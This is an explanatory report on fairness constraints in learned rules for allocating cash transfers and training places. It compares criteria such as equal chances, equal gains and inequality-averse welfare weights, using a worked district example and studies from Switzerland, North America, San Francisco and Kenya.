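In *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data*, Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel (2023) use a stricter definition that also bars the rule from taking group membership as an input. They train one neural network to compress a household's characteristics, a second to predict the outcome from the compressed version, and a third to predict the group from it. They adjust the first network until the second predicts well and the third does no better than chance. Any rule that uses only the compressed data then gives the groups nearly equal chances. However, the compressed data have no everyday meaning, so an agency could not explain a rejection.

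In the district, only a lottery satisfies the stricter definition, because a rule that uses only the number of working adults gives the two groups equal chances only if it gives one-adult and two-adult households equal chances. The lottery's total gain is 18,200. In expectation it serves the same 120 female-headed and 280 male-headed households as the rule that uses sex, but it chooses them without regard to gain. The average gain falls from 17 to 14 for female-headed households and from 24 to 20 for male-headed ones, so the ban on using sex makes both groups worse off here.

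Giving every group an equal chance of receiving a benefit is not always desirable. Bearth and colleagues give the example of courses in the local language, which would only delay native speakers' return to work. They consider the criterion most relevant when a benefit helps every group, even if by different amounts. A weaker version requires equal chances only among households that are alike in some legitimate respect, but people can disagree about which characteristics are legitimate. If the number of working adults counts as legitimate, the impact-based rule passes, although it serves 17% of one group and 50% of the other.

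### Equal gains and the worst-off group

Value fairness concerns results. Frauen and colleagues write $V_s(\pi)$ for the average outcome of group $s$ under the rule and define two versions. "Envy-free" fairness limits the difference between groups to a tolerance $\delta$, and max-min fairness makes the lowest group average as high as possible:

$$|V_1(\pi) - V_0(\pi)| \le \delta \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_\pi \, \min_s \, V_s(\pi)$$

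To learn an envy-free rule, they subtract a penalty from the estimated average outcome:

$$\hat{V}(\pi) - \lambda\,|\hat{V}_1(\pi) - \hat{V}_0(\pi)|$$

A larger $\lambda$ reduces the difference but also lowers the average. The method can use doubly robust estimates, but it needs enough data on every group. The guarantee that Frauen and colleagues prove for the max-min rule weakens as the smallest group's share of the population shrinks, roughly in inverse proportion.

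A programme must decide whether to equalise outcomes or gains. Viviano and Bradic, unlike Frauen and colleagues, use each group's average gain, $W_s(\pi)$. Equalising gains in the district takes about 158 transfers to female-headed households and 242 to male-headed ones. Each group then gains about 20.8 per household on average, for a total of about 20,760. Max-min fairness applied to gains selects the same rule, because any further transfer to one group lowers the other's average gain.

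The programme cannot equalise outcomes. If all 300 female-headed households receive a transfer, their average consumption rises from 100 to 135, while male-headed households average 160 without one. A rule that minimised this gap would leave the other 100 transfers unspent, because giving them to male-headed households with two working adults would widen the gap from 25 to about 34. Max-min fairness applied to outcomes also serves all 300 female-headed households but does not determine how to use the remaining 100 transfers, so the programme needs a second criterion.

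A small change in $\lambda$ can also change the rule abruptly. If the programme penalises differences in average gains, the impact-based rule stays the same for values of $\lambda$ below about 0.16 and equalises gains for any value above that. The change would be more gradual with real households, which differ in more ways than the four types in the example, but an official still could not tell from $\lambda$ alone how many women the rule would serve.

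Frauen and colleagues prove that max-min fairness adds nothing when a rule may use group membership and faces no other restriction. The planner treats everyone who benefits, which gives each group its best possible result. The proof assumes no budget limit. With only 400 transfers, the groups compete for them, and the max-min rule differs from the impact-based one.

A simulation by Frauen and colleagues shows how equal chances can conflict with good results for a group. They generated 3,000 records loosely based on lending decisions and compared rules by the average outcome for each group.

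| Rule | Overall | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | 1.24 | 0.74 | 1.46 |
| Equal chances | 1.03 | 0.01 | 1.46 |
| Equal chances and max-min | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Requiring equal chances removed almost all of group 0's result and did not help group 1. Adding the max-min requirement brought group 0's result roughly back to its original level but halved group 1's. Neither group did better than it had without any requirement. The simulated data favour this outcome, and other data could behave differently, but this example shows that a rule can pass a fairness test without helping either group.

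Fairness in who is served is easier for an outsider to check than fairness in gains. Anyone with a list of applicants and recipients can compare the shares served. Checking gains requires estimating what recipients would have had without the transfer, and the gains depend on how households use it.

### Weighting gains by poverty

A planner can also avoid comparing groups altogether and count each gain according to how poor the household is. The usual tool is a function that the economist Anthony Atkinson proposed in 1970:

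$$W(y) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{y^{1-\eta}}{1-\eta} & \text{if } \eta \neq 1 \\[2mm] \ln y & \text{if } \eta = 1 \end{cases}$$

Here $y$ is the household's consumption and $\eta$ is inequality aversion. The slope of the function, $y^{-\eta}$, is the welfare weight, or how much one more unit of consumption counts. At $\eta = 0$ every unit counts equally, and the rule is impact-based. As $\eta$ rises, the rule moves closer to a need-based one. The logarithm and the function $-1/y$ from earlier sections correspond to $\eta = 1$ and $\eta = 2$.

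To learn a rule, analysts multiply each household's estimated gain by its weight and rank households by the product. Without help, female-headed households in the district consume 100 and male-headed ones 160, so a unit of gain to a female-headed household counts as much as $1.6^\eta$ units to a male-headed one. A female-headed household with one working adult gains 30, and a male-headed household with two gains 60. The female-headed household ranks higher when $1.6^\eta$ exceeds 2, or when $\eta$ is above about 1.5. If the planner applies the full function to the whole gain instead of the weight at the starting point, the threshold is about 1.4, because a gain of 60 lifts the male-headed household to a level at which further consumption counts for less.

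Below the threshold, the programme selects the same households as it would under the impact-based rule. Above it, the programme serves all 300 female-headed households, as it does with $-1/y$. Raising the value from 1.4 to 1.6 changes who receives 250 transfers, so two officials who favour these values may disagree more than they think.

Weights treat a poor male-headed household the same as an equally poor female-headed one, and they do not require data on the head's sex. They help women as a group only to the extent that women's households are poorer. They also require an estimate of each household's consumption without help, and a high $\eta$ magnifies errors in that estimate. At $\eta = 2$, overestimating a widow's consumption by 10% reduces her weight by about 17%. Körtner and Bach (2023), whom Bearth and colleagues cite, built the decision-maker's inequality aversion into rules that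 assign unemployed people to training.

### Which requirements conflict

The table below compares the rules. The gap in average consumption between the two groups was 60 before the transfers.

| Rule | Female-headed served | Male-headed served | Total gain | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact-based | 50 | 350 | 24,000 | 80 |
| Equal chances | 120 | 280 | 21,900 | 67 |
| Equal gains | 158 | 242 | 20,760 | 60 |
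| Equal chances, sex not used | 120 | 280 | 18,200 | 66 |
| Equal chances and equal gains | 120 | 280 | 17,000 | 60 |
| Inequality aversion above 1.5 | 300 | 100 | 16,500 | 34 |
| Equal gains, sex not used | 150 | 250 | 15,710 | 60 |

A rule can give male- and female-headed households both equal chances and equal gains, but only by reducing what male-headed households gain, with no benefit to female-headed households. With 120 transfers, female-headed households can gain at most 17 on average. To lower the average for male-headed households to 17, the programme has to give 245 of their 280 transfers to those with one working adult and pass over others that would have gained more.

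Requiring equal gains also conflicts with banning the use of sex as an input. A rule based solely on the number of working adults can equalise gains only by directing most transfers to one-adult households, in which women are overrepresented. The average gain in each group is then 15.7, compared with 20.8 when the rule can use sex.

No useful rule can satisfy all three requirements of equal chances, equal gains and a ban on using sex. Equal chances and the ban on using sex together require a lottery, under which female-headed households gain 35 per transfer on average and male-headed households gain 50, so the gains are equal only if nobody receives a transfer.

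### The least unfair rule on the Pareto frontier

Viviano and Bradic start from the problem that a programme can count as perfectly fair while treating nobody. In their simplest example, members of the disadvantaged group receive a benefit with probability $\beta_1$ and everyone else with probability $\beta_0$. The benefit raises outcomes by $\tau_1$ and $\tau_0$ on average. The planner measures unfairness as the difference in gains, $|\tau_1\beta_1 - \tau_0\beta_0|$, which is zero when both probabilities are zero.

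They exclude such solutions by first restricting the choice to the Pareto frontier, which consists of the rules under which neither group's welfare can rise without a fall in the other's. A rule lies on the frontier if it maximises some weighted average of the two groups' gains. Let $\bar{W}_\alpha$ be the highest value of that average when the disadvantaged group has weight $\alpha$. The planner then solves

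$$\min_{\pi}\ \text{UnFairness}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha W_1(\pi) + (1-\alpha) W_0(\pi) \ge \bar{W}_\alpha \ \text{ for some } \alpha \in (0,1)$$

The planner accepts any weight $\alpha$ and chooses the one whose best rule is least unfair. If the law bans the use of sex, the planner looks for the frontier only among rules that obey the ban.

The algorithm first estimates the gains with a doubly robust method. Analysts then take about $\sqrt{n}$ evenly spaced values of $\alpha$, where $n$ is the number of households in the data (50 values for 2,500 households), and find the highest weighted average for each. Finally, they search for the rule with the lowest estimated unfairness among those that come within a small margin of the highest weighted average for at least one $\alpha$. Viviano and Bradic prove that the unfairness of the learned rule exceeds the lowest possible level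 on the frontier by an amount that shrinks at the rate $1/\sqrt{n}$. When the characteristics divide households into a limited number of types, a computer can solve the problem exactly and quickly. For more flexible rules, computing time may grow exponentially with the sample size, and analysts may have to stop the search early and accept a known margin of error.

The planner still has to define unfairness. Viviano and Bradic consider several measures:

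- The gap in chances is $E[\pi \mid S=0] - E[\pi \mid S=1]$.
- The gap in gains is $W_0(\pi) - W_1(\pi)$.
- Incentive compatibility measures how much households would gain by misreporting their group. The equal-chances rule that uses sex does poorly on it, since a male-headed household would improve its chances by naming a woman as its head.
- Envy compares a household's outcome with the one it would have had with the other group's characteristics and treatment.

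The last measure takes its name from an older idea in economics, that an allocation is fair if nobody prefers another person's share to their own. The "envy-free" fairness of Frauen and colleagues compares the average outcomes of the two groups. Envy instead compares a group's average outcome with the average it would have had in the other group's position, so a rule can pass one test and fail the other. For members of group $s_2$, envy towards group $s_1$ is

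$$A(s_1, s_2; \pi) = E\big[V_{\pi(X(s_1),s_1)}(X(s_1), s_2)\big] - E\big[V_{\pi(X(s_2),s_2)}(X(s_2), s_2)\big]$$

where $X(s)$ stands for the characteristics a household would have if it belonged to group $s$, and $V$ is its expected outcome given the chance of treatment in the subscript. The first term asks how a female-headed household would fare with the land, education and chances of a transfer that come with a male head. Estimating it requires the assumption that nothing that shapes a household's outcomes also determines its group. Viviano and Bradic consider this reasonable for a person's sex. It is much less so for the sex of a household head, because widowhood, divorce and migration affect both who heads the household and how poor it is.

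In the district, the split that the method selects depends heavily on the measure of unfairness. If the rule may use sex and serves the highest-gaining households within each group, every split from 0 to 300 transfers for female-headed households lies on the frontier. Minimising the absolute gap in chances selects 120, and minimising the absolute gap in gains selects about 158. If the planner keeps the sign, so that an advantage for women counts as negative unfairness, the method selects all 300. The planner therefore has to defend the measure, because it indirectly determines the weight on each group. Viviano and Bradic see it as an advantage of their method that the planner need not defend particular weights, which would be hard to justify to the public.

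Their method also gives efficiency absolute priority over fairness. It always ranks equal chances alone (average gains of 17 for women and 24 for men) above equal chances with equal gains (17 for both), because men do better and women no worse. Few people would object to this, but some might if land were scarce and richer households could use the extra money to outbid poorer ones. That harm would not appear in an estimate that leaves out how neighbours' transfers affect each household. Bearth and colleagues point out that some planners may accept a loss of welfare in one group for a fairer result, which this approach rules out.

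### Offers and take-up

The rules so far assume that every household offered a transfer receives it. Many do not, for example because the office is a day's journey away, the form is in another language or nobody can look after the children. Suppose 90% of male-headed households in the district collect the transfer they are offered, but only 60% of female-headed ones do. If both groups have the same chance of an offer, 252 male-headed households (36%) and 72 female-headed households (24%) receive the money. For both groups to receive it at the same rate, about 157 offers would have to go to female-headed households and 243 to male-headed ones. About 31% of each group would then receive the money.

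Zhou therefore applies the fairness requirement to take-up. Let $T(\pi)$ be 1 if a household receives the benefit when the agency makes offers according to $\pi$, and 0 otherwise. The planner solves

$$\max_\pi\ E[Y(\pi)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[T(\pi) \mid S=0] - E[T(\pi) \mid S=1] \le \delta$$

The value of an offer is $\tau(x,s)\,\kappa(x,s)$, where $\kappa$ is how much an offer raises the chance that the household takes up the benefit. A programme that ranks households by this product favours those that are easy to reach. In a constructed example in which both groups benefited equally, Zhou showed that a characteristic related only to take-up, such as distance from a clinic, could create a disparity of 12 percentage points in offers. Removing that characteristic from the rule cut the disparity to less than one point and lowered the value of the programme by 1.4%.

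The solution to the constrained problem sets a higher threshold for one group and a lower one for the other. If offers raise take-up for everyone and there is no budget limit, the agency makes an offer to a male-headed household when its gain exceeds $\lambda/p_0$, and to a female-headed household when its gain exceeds $-\lambda/p_1$. Here $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the groups' shares of the population, and $\lambda$ rises as the tolerance $\delta$ becomes stricter. Because the second threshold can be negative, the rule may meet its target by offering the benefit to women whom it would slightly harm. A programme would need a separate condition to prevent that. Some targets are also unreachable, for example if few women would respond even if all of them received an offer, so Zhou recommends calculating the feasible range beforehand.

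The method assumes that an offer affects outcomes only through take-up and that households will keep responding as they have in the past. The second assumption fails when an agency improves its outreach, which is often the better remedy. Zhou examined text messages that reminded food-assistance recipients in San Francisco of an annual interview, and attributed the racial disparity in the reminders' value mainly to differences in how recipients responded. Changing who receives a reminder does not remove the obstacles that keep people from the interview. Zhou therefore recommends first using disparity measures to find where a gap arises, and advises against imposing all of them as constraints at once.

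### Constraining the estimates instead of the rule

Some researchers impose fairness earlier, when they estimate treatment effects. Kim and Zubizarreta (2023), in *Fair and Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Policy Learning*, fit a function $\hat{\tau}(x,s) = \beta^\top b(x,s)$, where $b$ is a list of terms built from the household's characteristics and group, and $\beta$ holds their weights:

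$$\min_\beta\ E\big[(Y^{(1)} - Y^{(0)} - \hat{\tau}(X,S))^2\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \big|E[\hat{\tau} \mid S=0] - E[\hat{\tau} \mid S=1]\big| \le \delta$$

Standard software can solve this problem once analysts have replaced the unobserved outcomes with doubly robust estimates. The error depends on the product of the errors in the two models those estimates combine. If each error shrinks at the slow rate $n^{-1/4}$, the product still shrinks at $n^{-1/2}$, so analysts can use flexible machine learning methods without losing accuracy in large samples. Kim and Zubizarreta also derive an upper limit on the welfare loss, which includes a separate term for the fairness constraint. In their simulation, the first reductions in unfairness hardly lowered welfare, but later ones lowered it by rapidly increasing amounts.

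They warn that fair estimates do not guarantee a fair rule, and the district illustrates why. True gains average 35 in female-headed households and 50 in male-headed ones. With $\delta = 0$, the closest estimates that satisfy the constraint add 10.5 to every female-headed household's gain and subtract 4.5 from every male-headed one's. Both averages are then 45.5, but the order of the household types at the top does not change:

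| Household | True gain | Constrained estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Female-headed, two working adults | 60 | 70.5 |
| Male-headed, two working adults | 60 | 55.5 |
| Female-headed, one working adult | 30 | 40.5 |
| Male-headed, one working adult | 40 | 35.5 |

The estimates meet the constraint exactly, but the 400 transfers still go to the households with two working adults, and the rule serves 17% of one group and 50% of the other.

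Constraining the estimates to be equal also hides information that a programme needs. Rehill and Biddle (2023), in *Fairness Implications of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation with Machine Learning Methods*, argue that fairness criteria designed for predictions generally do not suit estimates of treatment effects. If a linguistic minority gains little from a service because staff do not speak its language, officials need to see the low estimate so that they can fix the service.

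Rehill and Biddle make an exception for policy learning. A person who sees a low estimate for the minority can respond by improving the service, but a learned rule that determines eligibility would exclude the minority, which a fairness constraint can prevent. Fairness criteria therefore apply to the decisions a rule makes, but much less well to the estimates behind them. Some criteria lose part of their meaning even for decisions. A bank can eventually see which borrowers repaid, but no agency ever observes a household's treatment effect, so a test that compares "households that truly benefit" relies on the same kind of estimates as the rule it is testing.

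Rehill and Biddle add that a low treatment effect does not show that a group deserves less help. They cite a trial in Niger in which very poor people benefited more from transfers sent by mobile phone than from cash. If the programme had expanded into areas with poor mobile coverage, people there would probably have gained less because they were already worse served.

### Parity, inequality and power

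Kasy and Abebe object to testing fairness between groups at all. They also criticise tests that accept any inequality the decision-maker's own objective can justify. This narrower criticism applies only partly to equal chances and equal gains, since both can override a ranking by expected gain, but the wider objection still applies. According to *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021), Kasy and Abebe propose examining how an algorithm affects inequality, whose interests its objective serves, and who chooses that objective.

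A parity test can miss a widening gap between groups. When the district's programme must give both groups equal chances, it serves 40% of each, but male-headed households gain more per transfer, so the gap in average consumption grows from 60 to 67. Requiring equal gains instead keeps the gap at 60. Neither requirement addresses inequality within a group. Under both rules, all 350 male-headed households with one working adult receive nothing, and so do more than half of the female-headed households with one working adult.

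One reply is to put inequality into the objective. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* considers the case in which the decision-maker's goal and the measure of inequality are the same, and Atkinson's function is one way to do this for household consumption. In the district, setting inequality aversion high enough narrows the gap to 34. A defender of parity can add that a single programme controls whom it turns away, though it may have neither the money nor the mandate to correct a country's inequality. Equal access may also matter in itself, and it can still be checked when estimates of gains and consumption are poor. These arguments justify using parity alongside a measure of inequality, but not in place of one.

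The objection about power is harder to answer with a formula, because somebody has to choose the formula. But we can at least work out the relative weight that a choice implies for each group's gains. The impact-based rule makes sense only if a unit of gain to a female-headed household counts for at most twice as much as a unit to a male-headed one, while serving all 300 female-headed households makes sense only if it counts for at least twice as much. An agency that published the relative weight it used would give the people affected something definite to dispute, although they would still need a way to make the agency change it.

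## What the constraints cost when tried on programme data

In the invented district, every household's true gain is known, so the total gain lost to a fairness constraint can be calculated exactly. In real programmes, researchers have to estimate that loss. They have tried this with records from a student entrepreneurship programme in North America, courses for unemployed people in Switzerland and food assistance in San Francisco. In all three cases, they calculated what a rule would have achieved without using it to allocate places.

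### Valuing a rule that nobody has used

Computer scientists call the technique off-policy evaluation, "policy" being their word for an allocation rule. Suppose a lottery gave half of 2,000 households a grant, and analysts want to know how a rule that serves only landless households would have performed. They take the landless households that won and the landowning households that lost, because the lottery happened to treat these as the rule would have. Each had a one-in-two chance of ending up in this set, so each counts twice. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, gives the general formula:

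$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{T_i Y_i}{e(X_i)}\,\pi(X_i) + \frac{(1-T_i)\,Y_i}{1-e(X_i)}\,\big(1-\pi(X_i)\big)\right]$$

Here $T_i$ is 1 if household $i$ received the benefit and 0 if not, $Y_i$ is its recorded outcome, and $e(X_i)$ is the probability that a household with characteristics $X_i$ receives the benefit. Doubly robust estimates add a model of outcomes to this weighting.

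The method needs records of everything that influenced both who received the benefit and how they fared. This is not a concern if a lottery chose the recipients, but it is if officials used their judgement. Every kind of household must also have had some chance of receiving the benefit and some chance of not receiving it. If only one in 50 households of a given kind received a grant, each recipient counts 50 times, so a few unusual ones can change the result substantially. One household's grant must not affect its neighbours, and future applicants must resemble past ones and respond in the same way.

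Kitagawa and Tetenov proved an upper bound on their method's worst-case shortfall. Opocher reports that this bound is proportional to $\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{v/n}$, where $n$ is the sample size, $v$ measures how flexible the candidate rules are, and $\kappa$ is a lower limit on every household's chance of receiving the benefit and of not receiving it. More flexible rules therefore need more data, especially if the programme rarely served some kinds of household.

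Analysts also tend to overrate a rule when they use the same records to choose and value it, because chance partly determines which rule scores best. *Policy Learning with Confidence* (2025) used data on 691 people, with five possible treatments and four combinations of sex and marital status, which already allow $5^4 = 625$ different rules. It recommends considering the precision of each estimate when choosing a rule.

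### Places on an entrepreneurship programme

Viviano and Bradic used data on 335 final applicants to a training programme for North American undergraduates who wanted to start businesses. About 26% were women, and the programme had admitted 53% of the applicants. The outcome was whether a person worked in a startup after the programme ended. They limited the learned rules to 150 places and required each rule to select applicants whose weighted sum of characteristics exceeded a cutoff.

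In the first case, the rule could use an applicant's years to graduation, entrepreneurial experience, major, school rank and region. The table shows the estimated share of each group that would work in a startup. The last column combines the groups, weighting each by its share of the applicants.

| Rule | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average, may use sex | 0.376 | 0.272 | 0.300 |
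| Highest average, may not use sex | 0.288 | 0.285 | 0.286 |
| May not use sex, and women must gain at least as much as men | 0.331 | 0.265 | 0.283 |
| On the Pareto frontier, lowest signed gap in admissions | 0.432 | 0.224 | 0.279 |
| On the Pareto frontier, lowest absolute gap in admissions | 0.433 | 0.208 | 0.268 |

Forbidding the rule from using sex lowers the women's figure by 0.088 and raises the men's by 0.013. Among 89 women and 246 men, that is about eight fewer women in startups and three more men. The ban is meant to protect women, but they lose more from it than men gain, as in the land ownership example.

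The third rule leaves both groups worse off than the first. Viviano and Bradic take this kind of result as a warning against maximising welfare under fairness constraints, but most of the loss here comes from the ban. With the ban in place, requiring women to gain at least as much as men adds about four women and removes about five men, which is an ordinary trade-off between the groups.

The fourth rule minimises the signed gap, so it favours outcomes where women are ahead of men. Compared with the first rule, it adds about five women and removes about twelve men. The fifth rule aims at equal chances, but women do almost exactly as well under it and men do worse. Viviano and Bradic limited the computer's search time for both frontier rules, so a longer search might have found better ones.

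Their second case replaces most of the characteristics with the score that an interviewer gave each applicant. Banning the use of sex then lowers the average for women by 0.044, half as much as in the first case. Equalising chances of admission appears to cause no loss, because the rule with the smallest absolute gap in admissions gives both groups the same results as the unrestricted rule. In the first case, equalising chances lowered the overall average by about 0.03. The estimated loss from fairness constraints therefore depends on which variables the analyst includes.

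The estimated loss of 0.088 also depends on very few people, since the sample contains only about 50 women who were admitted and 39 who were not. If 30% of them went on to work in startups, a simple comparison of the two groups has a standard error of about 0.10. The error in comparing two rules is smaller, because only the women whom the rules treat differently contribute to it. If the rules disagree about 27 women, it is still about 0.05, which puts the estimated loss less than two standard errors from zero. Viviano and Bradic do not print standard errors beside their estimates, and they chose the rules and estimated their value on the same 335 people. Admission was also not random. They adjusted for a quality score and other characteristics, but the selectors may have noticed something that is not in the data.

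The figures depend heavily on how the analysis is set up, as a second study of the same applicants shows. In *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026) allowed 179 places instead of 150, used a somewhat different set of characteristics and predicted outcomes with a logistic regression. Their best unconstrained rule had an average outcome of 0.23, lower than the 0.300 that Viviano and Bradic had estimated with fewer places. When they applied Viviano and Bradic's method with equal admissions as the fairness aim, the average fell to 0.15. Their own method, which balances equal admissions, equal outcomes and a high average, reached 0.22. It also cut their measure of unequal admission between women and men with the same recorded characteristics from 0.68 to 0.09.

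These results could be read as showing a loss from fairness of either 0.01 or 0.08, and the sample is too small to decide between them. Bian and colleagues also mention that the 2017 study by Lyons and Zhang, which supplied the data, found a minimal short-term effect on minorities, a term that includes women in this context. Without a limit on places, the best rule that Bian and colleagues found admits everyone, which removes the disparity in admissions.

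### Courses for unemployed people in Switzerland

Bearth and colleagues had far more data. From Swiss records of people aged 24 to 55 who were registered as unemployed in 2003, they kept 64,262 in German-speaking areas. They used 80% of these people to estimate effects and learn rules, and held back the other 12,853 to evaluate the rules on records that had not been used to choose them. The sensitive attributes were sex and nationality, which together form four groups, such as foreign women and Swiss men. The decision trees could use age, past earnings and whether a person had a degree, and some versions also used the sensitive attributes.

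The outcome is the number of months in work during the 31 months after a programme starts. Bearth and colleagues measure disparity with Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (no association between a person's group and the assigned course) to 1 (a perfect association).

| Rule | Months in work | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' actual decisions | 14.53 | 0.065 |
| Best predicted course for each person | 18.17 | 0.097 |
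| The same, with fairness-adjusted predictions | 18.15 | 0.028 |
| Decision tree using sex and nationality | 17.91 | 0.459 |
| Tree without sex and nationality | 17.88 | 0.266 |
| Tree with adjusted predictions | 17.88 | 0.248 |
| Readable tree with adjusted characteristics | 17.88 | 0.087 |
| Readable tree with both adjusted | 17.88 | 0.077 |
| Computer course for everyone | 17.87 | 0.000 |

Each fairness adjustment reduces time in work by less than one day per person over the 31 months. Cramér's V falls from 0.459 to 0.077, a substantial reduction in disparity. If there were just two groups of equal size, this would mean that the difference in the share sent to vocational training shrank from about 37 percentage points to 6. Using a readable tree instead of the best prediction for each person reduces time in work by about nine days per person.

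The loss from making the rules fairer is small here, partly because the trees gain little by distinguishing between people. The tree that uses sex and nationality adds only about one day compared with sending everyone to a computer course, and the readable tree with both adjustments loses three quarters of that day. For employment in the last 12 months of the period, the tree's advantage over a single course for everyone is nearly four days, and the same adjustments remove about half a day. The loss could be much larger in a programme whose benefit varies more between people.

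Deleting sensitive attributes, as is commonly advised, did not consistently reduce disparity in the Swiss data. Deleting sex and nationality reduced the disparity for employment over the whole period, though it remained large. It increased the disparity for employment in the second year and for employment in the last 12 months, where Cramér's V rose from 0.252 to 0.354. For both of these outcomes, the tree relied on stand-ins for the deleted attributes.

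The average loss in expected employment is less than a day, but some people see larger changes. Bearth and colleagues compared the tree without sex and nationality with the readable tree that had both adjustments, and clustered people by how much their expected employment changed. About 90% saw no change on average. Another 577 people lost, including 185 who lost about two months each, and 595 gained, including 196 who gained about two months each.

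Both winners and losers were older (about 42) than the people whose prospects stayed the same (about 36), and had earned much less before losing their jobs. Women made up more than half of each of the four affected clusters. The constraint therefore redistributed opportunities among people with weak prospects and took little from those with strong ones. Cramér's V would not show this to an agency that wanted to help the most vulnerable.

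These results depend on some generous assumptions. Caseworkers chose who took which course, so the estimates are right only if the records include the reasons for their choices. Only 1.4% of the people in the test sample had taken a computer course, but the adjusted trees would send more than 80% there. The comparison between 14.5 months under the caseworkers and about 18 under the learned rules is therefore extrapolated from a small and possibly unusual set of people. Bearth and colleagues also set no limit on places. All their learned rules give everyone a course, although only about a quarter of people actually received one. Most aid agencies have to decide who gets nothing, and the study doesn't test that decision.

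*From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods* (Zezulka and Genin, 2024) uses Swiss unemployment records to simulate rules that allocate a limited number of programme places based on each person's predicted risk of long-term unemployment. Predictions without any fairness constraint produced the smallest gap between women and men in later unemployment. Adding places narrowed the gap in the simulation. When the people at highest risk had priority, it was 3.2 percentage points with programmes of their existing size and 0.9 points with programmes five times as large.

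### Reminders to keep food assistance

In the Swiss simulations, everyone takes the course that the rule assigns. But the text messages that Zhou studied in San Francisco work only if people respond to them. The messages reminded recipients of SNAP, the main US food assistance programme, about their annual interview. Those who missed it lost their benefits even if they were still eligible. The data came from a randomised trial of the reminders.

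The value of a reminder again depends on the client's responsiveness and gain, which here means the extra benefits in the following year from completing the interview. More non-white clients than white ones stood to gain a large amount, but white clients were more likely to respond strongly to a reminder. Expected gain and responsiveness were also less closely related among non-white clients, with a rank correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.68 among white clients. A correlation of 1 would mean that clients with more to gain were always more responsive.

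Zhou then simulated sending reminders to the clients for whom a reminder had the highest expected value. Among those selected, white and non-white clients stood to gain similar amounts from the interview, but white clients responded more to the reminders across a wide range of budgets. Giving both groups the same share of reminders would therefore probably not increase their completed interviews equally.

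The trial assigned reminders by lottery, but clients chose whether to complete the interview. Zhou therefore has to assume that the recorded characteristics explain that choice well enough. If people who knew they no longer qualified skipped the interview, the analysis would overstate how much the interview itself helped. Zhou also used this case to locate the disparity and did not calculate how much would be lost by imposing a fairness constraint.

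Zhou did optimise rules in a second application, on electronic monitoring of defendants awaiting trial in Cook County, Illinois. A redesigned scorecard lowered the worst-case gap between groups from 5.7 to 2.5 percentage points, even though its objective did not penalise disparity. Where the existing rule is poor, a better one can therefore reduce disparity without sacrificing the objective. But monitoring is a burden, so the result offers little guidance on how to share out a scarce benefit.

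### The missing test on poor households

All three programmes operate in rich countries with good administrative records, and the entrepreneurship and Swiss data describe individuals rather than households. The wider field also favours such settings. According to *Data-Automated Policy Learning for Nonlinear Welfare* (2026), which tests an objective that penalises unequal incomes, a US job training trial has become a benchmark for research on policy learning.

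One rich-country study does concern households in severe need. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) used records of services for homeless people to compare two measures of fairness, one based on how much a service improves a household's prospects and the other on how far the household falls short of its best possible result. The two measures gave different answers about whether the actual allocation favoured households with children or those without, so the choice of measure matters with real records as well as in the invented district.

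An agency also can't assume that a result from Switzerland will hold in rural Ethiopia. Opocher describes work by Adjaho and Christensen on when a rule remains a good choice in a new population. If only the outcomes shift, by no more than a set amount, the rule that was best in the old population still offers the best guaranteed result in the new one. If the mix of households also changes unpredictably, another rule may be better.

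No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested a fairness constraint between groups on a learned rule for poor households in a low-income country, although several come close. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* learns cash transfer rules from household surveys, but its rules minimise poverty after the transfers, with no fairness constraint between groups. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues use Ethiopia as a case study of whether to spend money on transfers or on collecting data about more households. They cite a review in which the median registry for proxy means tests covered only 21% of a country's households. A fairness constraint can equalise chances only among registered households.

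*Exploring the heterogeneous impacts of Indonesia's conditional cash transfer scheme (PKH)* (2025) also comes close to testing such constraints but does not. It reports small decision trees learned for a programme that encourages the use of maternal health care. The trees depended heavily on how many health workers a village had, and they changed considerably between two survey years. If transfers increase clinic visits most where clinics have staff, a rule that maximises visits would pass over villages that already lack care. A rule learned in one year might also not suit the next.

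*Evidence aggregation with ignorance in mind* (2025) reanalyses randomised trials of a programme that gave poor households assets, training and temporary support in Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan and Peru. Researchers could use these data to learn a rule from some of the households, impose each fairness constraint in turn and estimate the value of the resulting rules on the rest. Without enough female-headed households in each country, their estimates would be as uncertain as those for the 89 women who applied to the entrepreneurship programme.

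## Who gains most from aid: evidence from randomised trials

Fairness constraints matter most where disadvantaged households gain less from a benefit than others. A large enough randomised trial can show whether this is the case, at least for one programme in one place. In a Kenyan trial of cash transfers, most of the poorest households, many of which belonged to widows, were not among those that gained most. In Mexico, by contrast, the indigenous households that a cash programme ranked as poorer also gained more than others.

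### A cash transfer trial in western Kenya

The charity GiveDirectly paid the Kenyan transfers between 2014 and 2017 in Siaya County, a poor rural area. The trial covered 653 villages of about 100 households each. Households were eligible if they had a thatched roof rather than a metal one, and 35% to 40% qualified. In villages chosen at random, every eligible household received about 1,000 dollars by mobile phone in three instalments, equal to three quarters of an average household's annual spending. Each household chose which member received the money.

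Interviewers surveyed a sample of households before the transfers and again 9 to 31 months after the transfers were scheduled to start. In the second round, they reached over 90% of households in both kinds of village. To study who gained, Haushofer and colleagues used data from 4,749 eligible households with records from both rounds.

They predicted each household's need and gain from 16 characteristics of the kind that proxy means tests use, such as household size, children's ages, land, livestock and the number of meals eaten the day before. The characteristics also included widowhood and sex. The published list of predictors refers to a female respondent, while some of the results refer to a female head. These can differ because interviewers picked one partner at random in each couple, so many female respondents live in male-headed households.

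The researchers estimated gains with a causal forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree repeatedly splits households by their characteristics, using the splits that best separate large treatment effects from small ones. Averaging over many trees, each grown on a random part of the data, makes the predictions more stable. The researchers used an ordinary random forest to predict how much each household would consume per person without a transfer.

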